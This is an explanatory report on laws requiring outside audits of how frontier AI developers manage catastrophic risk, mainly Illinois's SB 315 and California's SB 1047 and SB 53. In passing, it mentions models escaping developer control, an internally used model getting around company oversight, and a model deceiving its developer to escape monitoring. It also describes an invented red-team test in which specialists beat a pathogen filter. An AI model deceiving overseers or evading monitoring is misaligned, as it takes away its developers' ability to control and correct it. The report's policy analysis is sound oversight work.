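# Legal requirements for independent audits of how frontier AI developers manage risk

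## What is an audit of how an AI developer manages risk?

An audit of how an AI developer manages risk is an examination, by an outside party, of the policies, roles, controls and decisions the company uses to try to keep its most capable models from causing a catastrophe. The auditor compares what the company did with stated criteria and writes a conclusion. Large companies have long had their accounts audited, but the legal duty for AI developers to have their risk management audited is new. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to impose it, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. The duty starts in January 2028.

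"Frontier models" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek among its examples.

The laws cover a narrow set of the risks such models pose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder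 or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a biased hiring tool or bad medical advice to one patient.

### What a frontier AI framework contains

Much of what an auditor checks comes from the frontier AI framework, a document that the developer writes and publishes to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Some laws call it a safety protocol, or a safety and security framework. The Illinois General Assembly listed ten topics that a framework must cover, and they are easiest to follow in the order they come up for a new model.

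The developer first sets capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The framework must describe these thresholds and how the developer determines whether a model has crossed one. If a model has, the developer applies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Before releasing the model, the developer must review both the risk assessment and the adequacy of the safeguards. It must do the same before using the model extensively inside the company, because a model can do damage before release. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

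The framework must describe how the company protects the model's weights from theft and tampering. The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. The framework must also describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include harm from a loss of control and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The remaining topics are how the company uses published standards and outside assessors, how it updates the framework, and how its internal governance makes people follow it.

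The Illinois list requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten topics, but it sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards. On the face of the text, a developer with lax thresholds and weak safeguards could still write a lawful framework, as long as it covers all ten topics. The developer then has to comply with that framework.

### The parts of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. The paper advocates such audits, so its case for them needs testing, but its definition is close to ordinary usage in accounting. Judging what an audit is worth requires examining each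 part of this definition.

**The subject** of an audit can be one model, one release decision or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue for the whole company, because auditors who look at one component tend to draw conclusions about everything else, which they call an abstraction error. In their example, a company guards its public interface well but its training servers poorly. An auditor who examined only the interface would pass the company, even though a competent thief could steal its model weights.

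**The criteria** are what the auditor judges the developer against. They can be a statute, an outside standard or the developer's own framework. The criteria for AI are much less detailed than the rules accountants audit against. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article from an advocacy group, names only one generally recognised AI risk management framework, a voluntary one that the US standards institute NIST released in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues describe the science of AI evaluation as immature and not yet rigorous.

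**The evidence** can be almost anything the company has, such as test logs, records of how it allocated computing power, board minutes, approval emails, release checklists, and interviews with staff. Some kinds are much stronger than others. A signed statement from management is easy to obtain but proves little. An auditor learns much more by rerunning one of the company's tests and getting the same result.

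**The level of assurance** is how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence. Limited assurance is lower and rests on less work. The wording of the conclusion usually shows which one applies. After a limited engagement, the auditor reports that nothing came to light to suggest a breach. After a reasonable one, the auditor states that the company complied in all material respects. Brundage and colleagues apply this pattern to AI in their sample conclusions. In the limited case, the auditor spent three weeks querying a system and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the stronger case, the auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release rule. They treat the stronger case as equivalent to reasonable assurance and propose two higher levels,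 since an audit at either of the first two may well miss deliberate deception.

The conclusion goes to a **recipient**, and often to several. The same paper proposes giving the full report to the company's board and executives, in some cases to a regulator, and a redacted or shortened version to everyone else. The choice of recipient affects what the audit can achieve, because a board can order a fix right away, whereas an insurer or a customer can only decide how far to trust the company.

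The audits described so far are external, but companies also have internal auditors, who are normally employees and report to management or the board. Internal auditors know the company's systems and can examine them every day, and external auditors can use much of what they find as evidence. Their weakness is that they work inside the company they audit. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. An external auditor has no launch date to meet, though it depends on the company for access and usually for its fee.

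### Four kinds of check that people confuse

A **model evaluation** tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A **compliance audit** checks whether the developer did what the law or its own framework requires. An **adequacy review** judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to control the risk. **Certification** is a formal statement, normally valid for a set period, that a product or an organisation meets a named standard. Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the study of companies as well as models, and "assessment" for anything that involves evaluation, verification or both.

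An invented example illustrates the differences. A developer called Larkfield has a framework with the rule "no release before two safeguard tests". It trains a model that crosses the framework's threshold for biology, and adds a filter to block dangerous questions. For the first test, hired specialists spend two weeks trying to get past the filter and succeed in 12 of 400 attempts. For the second, a script replays a collection of old attacks, and the filter stops them all. Larkfield releases the model the next day.

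A model evaluator would measure how often a determined user can beat the filter, which here was 3% of attempts, and judge how useful those 12 answers would be to someone who wants to make a weapon. The specialists Larkfield hired were model evaluators, and anyone who later audits the company can use their findings as evidence. But an evaluator has no reason to read Larkfield's framework.

A compliance auditor would start with the framework and check whether two tests took place, whether both finished before the release, and whether Larkfield tested the version it released or an earlier one. The auditor would compare the dates in the test logs with the release record and interview whoever signed off. In this case, the auditor would find that Larkfield kept its rule. The 12 successful attacks would not change that finding, because the rule requires two tests but does not require the model to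 pass them.

An adequacy reviewer would question the rule itself. The rule sets no pass mark, and replaying old attacks reveals little about new ones. A 3% failure rate might be tolerable for a spam filter but not for a filter on pathogen questions, where a single good answer could be enough to enable serious harm. The reviewer might well conclude that Larkfield followed its framework exactly and still should not have released the model.

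A developer can also fail a compliance audit when its safeguards work well. Suppose the filter had stopped every attack in both tests, but the second test ended a day after the release. The evaluator would report excellent results and the adequacy reviewer might have little to add, but the compliance auditor would still have to report a breach.

A certifier would compare Larkfield's procedures with a published standard and issue a certificate if they met it. A certificate appeals to customers because it gives them a plain yes or no, but AI systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that certifications downgrade automatically when something material changes. The word "certifying" can also mislead. In Illinois, the lead auditor signs the report "certifying the results of the audit", which vouches for the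 report but does not give the developer a certificate.

A model evaluation, however good, cannot replace the rest of an audit, even when the only question is whether one model is safe to release. Evaluators test the version that the company gives them, in the configuration that the company chooses, and only someone with access to the company's records can confirm that customers get the same thing. Tests of a public product also don't cover models that the company uses only internally, or show who can access the weights.

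### Which developers the laws cover

The frontier AI laws of California and Illinois cover developers of frontier models, which are models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic on two numbers. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. In Illinois, the framework and audit duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

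Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days of continuous work to reach 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that a handful of models exceed the threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The European Union's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. It presumes that models above that level pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

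The computing power used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, including ones that are no longer the most capable. It can also miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier models by performance, as those no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of tests, because capabilities relate more directly to risk. They are probably right about where the risk lies, but their definition is awkward as a legal test. A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, but it cannot know how its model will rank until it has finished the model and seen what rivals have released.

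The revenue test also has odd effects. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing is exempt from the audit, however capable its model. The same laboratory would count as large if it were a subsidiary of a large corporation, because the parent's revenue is included in the total. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise legislators to provide ways to change both the numbers and the measures behind them. In Illinois, a state agency must produce a report each year, the first by January 2029, in which it may recommend updates to the Act.

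Lawyers' accounts of New York's thresholds conflict. Levi and colleagues at Skadden describe an additional test of more than $100 million in computing costs and a casualty threshold of 100 people, compared with 50 in California and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of New York's law as amended. The Skadden figures most likely come from the law before it was amended.

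### Where the main texts stand

As of December 2026, no state yet requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties follow a year later. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), but it contains no audit requirement. The Transparency Coalition also lists laws that concern the auditors themselves, including two California laws of 2026 that provide for standards and a public register, and a Virginia law that orders a study of licensing.

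| Text | Place | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | California | Vetoed |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | California | In force |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | California | Enacted, not yet applicable |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted, not yet applicable |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Illinois | Enacted, not yet applicable |
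| HB 797 | Virginia | In force |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Union | In force |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Union | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | United States (federal) | Proposed |

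## What did California's SB 1047 require, and why did later bills drop the audit?

California nearly required audits two years before Illinois did. In late August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, contained an audit requirement for part of the summer of 2025 but became law that year without one.

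### The audit clause in the final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone who trained a covered model. Until 2027, that meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that fine-tuned a covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Unlike the Illinois audit duty, the bill had no revenue test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power behind any model then in existence, so the audit duty would have applied to future models.

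SB 1047 required each developer of a covered model to retain a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to perform "an independent audit of compliance" with the bill's safety duties. The developer chose the auditor. The auditor had to follow best practices for auditors and, once they existed, state regulations, and was entitled to any unredacted material the audit required. The bill did not define "third-party" or "independent".

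The auditor's report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply
- any breaches the auditor found, and any recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its own people follow the rules. The bill singled out one of them, requiring the auditor to assess how the developer designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. Suppose a company appoints a head of AI safety compliance but gives that person no power to delay a launch. An auditor who only looked for breaches might find none that year, but SB 1047 would have required the auditor to report the weakness anyway.

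The auditor had to check whether the developer had met the bill's safety requirements. Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a frontier AI framework). Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or another harm of similar gravity. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

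Those last two duties depend on the terms "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", so an auditor has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough and cannot just compare dates in a log. This compliance audit therefore included a good deal of adequacy review. Larkfield, the invented company whose filter let through 3% of attacks, would have passed an audit against its own two-test rule, but an SB 1047 auditor would also have had to consider whether releasing a model with that filter was reasonable.

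The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. The list was part of the enforcement provisions, but an auditor could have used it too. Still, many auditors would probably have hesitated to give a firm opinion on such an open standard, and might have focused mostly on duties that are easier to verify.

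Other provisions would have made the developer easier to audit. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General. The statement had to assess the risk that the protocol would be insufficient even if everyone followed it, so an auditor could have tested management's own view of whether the protocol was adequate.

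### The state's rules for auditors

SB 1047 left the details of auditing to an existing state body, the Government Operations Agency. The agency was to issue binding audit requirements by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the process. These had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST.

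A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations before they took effect. Five seats were for people from the open-source community, the AI industry, and the fields of weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and critical-infrastructure cybersecurity. Two were for academics who specialise in AI. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, which would have made it hard to give the industry seat to anyone who held shares in a leading developer.

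The audit duty began a year before the deadline for the regulations, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow, in a field that had very few. The audit clause also contained a drafting error. It told auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of another section, but subdivision (d) covers computing thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). The mistake looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and a court would probably have read the clause as referring to subdivision (e).

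The bill also had clauses on penalties and on publishing and keeping the audit report. A later section compares these with the clauses in other laws.

### From a certificate before release to a yearly report

Two months earlier, in June 2024, the bill had reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection with a state process for accrediting auditors, which it described as "optional". The committee amended the bill to make auditing mandatory. From 1 January 2028, the amended bill would have barred a developer from using or releasing a covered model until an auditor accredited by a new body, the Frontier Model Division, had issued a certificate of compliance.

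In the same amendments, the committee removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers avoid the bill's other duties by certifying for themselves that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The committee reasoned that it made little sense for the bill to treat very large models as inherently risky and then excuse some of them. The developers most eager to avoid an audit could have tried to use the exemption to escape it.

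The Assembly amended the bill four times after that hearing, the last time on 22 August, according to the history at the top of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The final version dropped the certificate, the accreditation scheme and the Frontier Model Division, and moved the start date up from 2028 to 2026.

The final version's yearly audit was a weaker check than the June version's certificate, but easier to comply with. Under the June version, an auditor could have stopped a release by refusing to sign, whereas under the final version the Attorney General would have had to go to court, even after a damning report. However, requiring a certificate before each release would have tied every launch to an auditor's schedule and given a few accredited firms a veto over the industry's products. The yearly audit would also have started sooner,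 though with less preparation, because the June version left time to accredit auditors before anybody needed one.

The underlying duty also softened. The June version required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. (In auditing, the phrase describes the auditor's confidence, but here it described the developer's promise.) The final text required only that the developer take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. An auditor can check reasonable care by examining what the developer did, whereas assurance is a claim about future outcomes, and probably no one in 2024 could have supported such a claim for a model ten times larger than any before it.

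### Newsom's veto

The committee's analysis of the successor bill a year later, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), reprints a long extract from Newsom's veto message. He made three main criticisms.

Newsom objected to regulating models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone deployed it in a high-risk setting or used it with sensitive data. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

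None of the reasons in that extract is specific to the audit. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security, which critics of audits also give, was about which models the bill covered. His first two criticisms do affect the audit, since auditors who visit only the developers of expensive models will miss a dangerous cheap one, but they apply equally to every other duty in the bill. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he rejected outside audits.

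The arguments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered in June 2024 were also mainly about parts of the bill other than the audit. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, objected that a developer could not judge whether a model qualified for the limited duty exemption without training it first, and could not train it without making that judgment. It also feared that the shutdown duty would make developers responsible for open-source copies they no longer controlled. The committee amended both clauses.

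The committee's general case for the bill is relevant to audits. Its analysis began with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The committee also argued that the bill was not onerous, because developers already claimed to carry out most of the risk assessments it required. If that claim is true, an audit mostly requires the auditor's fee and some of the developer's staff time, and if it is false, the case for an audit is stronger.

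### What the California Report argued for

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its findings are in the June 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report at length when it decided to restore an audit requirement.

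Bommasani and colleagues argue that making developers publish what they know leaves gaps, because the technology is so new and complex that developers do not fully understand the risks themselves. Outsiders can add to the evidence. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and their more varied backgrounds help them notice problems that a developer's staff would miss. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues also expect an effect on competition, because a company that cuts corners would stand out once all of its rivals publish verified results. They say verified good practice could also reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits.

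This is a good argument for letting outsiders test models, but a weaker one for the kind of audit in SB 1047. Such an audit involves internal records like board minutes, which a company will not open to the thousands of volunteers who can test a chatbot. The report also distinguishes third parties from "second-party contractors", whom the developer pays to evaluate its models. An auditor whom the developer selects and hires closely resembles a second party, so the report's point about freedom from commercial ties does not obviously apply. Its more basic point, that a company's own account of its risks needs outside verification, still does.

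Its historical evidence has limits too. The working group cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms, and suggested that independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage. The committee went further and wrote that independent audits could have altered the course of the climate crisis. That may be true, but it is a guess about what might have happened. In the energy case, the companies' own researchers had already found the problem, so the public needed disclosure of their findings at least as much as an independent assessment.

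The main practical objection to a mandate appeared in comments on the working group's March 2025 draft. Commenters said that third-party evaluation was an immature field without standards or a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the systems they wanted to examine.

### SB 53 gains an audit and loses it

When SB 53 reached the committee in July 2025, it required large developers to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but it did not require an audit. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, wrote with allied groups that the bill carried out four of the California Report's main recommendations, and an audit was not among them. The committee added the audit requirement, as it had added the mandatory certificate the year before. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also wrote AB 1405, one of the two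 California laws on AI auditors that followed in 2026.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the audit requirement, arguing that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without oversight, just as a teacher does not let students grade their own exams. It also argued that accountability should not have to wait for a catastrophe. The committee accepted that there were few qualified auditors, but said that governments can help create a market that serves the public when the economy does not produce one. It expected a legal duty with a distant start date to give auditors a reason to build up their businesses, so it set the start at 1 January 2030, which it called a four-year runway.

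Wiener agreed to the amendment. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols and whether any part of those protocols was too vague to assess compliance. The auditor would have had access to everything the developer produced to comply with the law, and to any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team would have had to include at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

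| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits begin | 2028 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Timing | Before use or release | Every year | Every year |
| Auditor's task | Certify compliance | Assess compliance with the bill's safety duties, and internal controls | Assess compliance with the developer's own protocol, and its clarity |
| Rules for auditors | State accreditation | State regulations | Required expertise only |

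SB 53 required much less of an auditor than SB 1047 had. Under SB 1047, the auditor had to compare the developer's conduct with a standard set by the bill, reasonable care. SB 53 set no standard for how safe a model had to be, so the auditor could only check whether the developer had done what it promised, and Larkfield would have passed. The question about vagueness was a sensible addition, because a developer that answers only to its own protocol has an incentive to write one too vague to break. But the auditor could do nothing about a vague protocol except report it. SB 53 also dropped the assessment of internal controls and the state regulations for auditors.

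Even this smaller audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, describes the bill as amended on 5 September. It lists 13 ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and the first is the removal of the audits due to start in 2030. Other changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers.

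It is fair to say that legislators dropped the audit to reduce industry opposition, but the analysis does not attribute the removal to any particular company or association. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. Some of these positions may have been out of date because the amendments were only days old.

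The analysis also does not explain what the opponents disliked about the audit. The July analysis records one objection specific to audits, the shortage of qualified auditors, which people had also raised against AB 1405 and two other California bills. The committee had already responded to that objection by delaying the duty, which was still more than four years away, so the shortage is an odd reason to delete it. Opponents may have doubted that there would be enough auditors even by 2030, or they may have objected to the cost or to the principle of outside scrutiny. The audit may also have been a bargaining concession. It was a recent addition that the sponsors had not listed among their priorities, so they lost less by giving it up than they would have by giving up the published frameworks or the incident reports.

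Large developers still have a duty to disclose. A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These provisions do not require it to use any, so a developer that relied entirely on its own staff could say so and comply.

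### New York, Illinois and Michigan

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement, but the record is less clear. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the act, which had just passed both houses in New York, required independent audits of compliance. The committee called this arguably the most significant difference from California's SB 53 and used it as a reason to add an audit to that bill. However, the committee cited an amended version of the act marked "A", which may not be the version that passed. If New York's legislators had already removed the audit, California was copying a provision that was no longer in the act.

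The law that New York finally adopted certainly did not keep the audit requirement, since Illinois was the first state to impose one. The Californian analyses don't explain who wanted it removed or why. New York's reasons may have differed from California's, even though both states dropped the audit.

Legislators also proposed audits in Illinois (HB 3506) and Michigan (HB 4668), but the first state audit mandate came from a different Illinois bill, SB 315.

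## What does the Illinois audit law require?

From 1 January 2028, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor checks whether the developer published and followed a frontier AI framework, and whether it met several related duties.

### Which developers need an audit, and from when

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, including those that have started but not finished training their first frontier model. It covers nongovernmental organisations of any kind but not government laboratories. The audit clause has no geographical limit. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the Act as covering developers that build, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Any company that offers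 a chatbot nationwide would meet that test.

The Act is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a retailer with billions in revenue downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it a little. The count of operations includes the original training run, so the retailer may have trained a frontier model. But its own training used far less than 10^26 operations, so it may not be a frontier developer. A draft of 19 May 2026 had two sentences meant to settle this, which the final text omits. A court would probably hesitate to require a catastrophic-risk framework from the retailer, but the Act does not rule it out.

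The Illinois General Assembly set the law's effective date at 1 January 2027 and delayed only the framework and audit requirements. Some published summaries give later dates. The law firm Cooley and NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) both say the law takes effect on 1 January 2028. A table in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* also puts transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections in 2028, but those clauses have no start date of their own, so they should apply as soon as the Act does.

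| Duty | Start |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure statement, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections, ban on misleading statements | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later |

For companies that are already large, the Illinois framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so an audit started that day would have no record of compliance with the Illinois framework duty to examine. These companies will have records from California, which has required them to publish and follow frameworks since January 2026, but the Illinois Act does not specify whether the first audit should cover those records.

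### What the auditor must determine

The audit is of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Levi and colleagues, Latham & Watkins and Cooley all describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, but the wording is narrower. Section 10 requires a large developer to:

- write, publish and comply with a framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
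- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, and about whether it follows its framework.

Other sections of the law contain the duties to report critical safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers and file a disclosure statement. A developer that hid an incident from the state would break the law, but the auditor would not necessarily have to report the violation. The auditor might still find it indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. If the developer commits in its framework to notifying the state, failing to do so also violates the framework.

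The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor the most room for judgement. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose filter let through 12 of 400 attacks, writes on its website that the filter "reliably blocks" questions about pathogens. To decide whether that claim is materially misleading, an auditor would have to consider how well the filter works. Larkfield has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It could also avoid the problem by making a weaker claim, since the Act sets no minimum level of performance for the filter.

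The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve. The report must also assess internal controls in detail, including the authority of senior staff, much as SB 1047 would have required. Finally, it must describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff, which gives readers some basis for judging the work.

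The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), an earlier draft that Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, required the auditor to report any noncompliance it identified. The final text lets the auditor leave out trivial breaches, such as a framework update posted a day late. But the auditor must decide how serious a breach has to be to count as material, and the Act offers no guidance. If Larkfield skipped one of its two safeguard tests before a minor release, two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether to report it.

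### The auditor clause

The draft of 11 May said almost nothing about who could do the work, except that the audit had to follow "best practices". At a committee hearing two days later, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The replacement text, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) and filed on 19 May, added the clause that is now law:

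- The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
- It must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models".
- The developer cannot hire an auditor if either of them has "a financial interest in the other party".
- The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the audit's results.

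Curran's neighbour would presumably now fail the competence test. But the Act does not require any agency to license auditors or check their qualifications before they start, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

An accounting firm without AI safety experts on its permanent staff could qualify as an auditor if it had experience contracting with them. Latham & Watkins expects the clause to shrink the pool of candidates considerably, because financial auditors may lack the technical expertise, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. By contrast, CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told reporters that both small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits.

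The clause uses several terms that the Act leaves undefined. American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover planning, evidence and scepticism, which would be useful in any audit, but not how to check a capability threshold for biological weapons. "Financial interest" clearly covers owning shares. It is less clear whether an auditor has a financial interest if it earns most of its income from the developer or also sells the developer consulting services. Because the Act expressly permits payment for audits, an ordinary audit fee cannot be a forbidden interest, however large.

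The Act also doesn't define "independent", "demonstrated competence" or "substantially complied", and it doesn't specify a level of assurance. Under SB 1047, a California agency would have written binding rules for auditors, but the Illinois Act doesn't assign that job to anyone. Unless the state issues guidance, the first auditors and their clients will have to define these terms and choose a level of assurance in their contracts, and a court might later disagree with their choices.

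### Access, confidentiality and security

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the Act. Published frameworks and reports may leave out trade secrets and security details, so an auditor with only the public versions could not check much.

The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor. It can limit note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove documents, require the auditor to read them on company premises, and demand confidentiality. It may do so only to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These concerns are serious because a developer's records may describe how to get past a filter on pathogen questions or where it stores its model weights.

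The same protocols could also make an audit much weaker. Auditors normally keep working papers so that a colleague or a court can later see what evidence supported the conclusion. An auditor who cannot take notes or keep copies may have little to show them. The Act exempts any working papers that reach the state from public-records requests, which implies that auditors will keep them, but it doesn't specify which rule takes precedence if a developer's restrictions make proper auditing impossible. An auditor could either refuse to sign the report or describe the restrictions in its account of the audit's methods, but has no regulator to appeal to during the audit.

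The access right also covers only "materials", which clearly include test logs and board minutes. The word is harder to apply to staff interviews or new tests on a model, though these often produce much better evidence than documents do. A careful auditor would write both into the contract before accepting the job. Latham & Watkins advises developers to prepare their security protocols early and put them in the same contract, so the two sides may well negotiate over access before the audit begins.

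### Complying through a federal standard

A developer can also satisfy the Act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one exists. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. To qualify, a federal text must:

- set requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois
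- aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways
- require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

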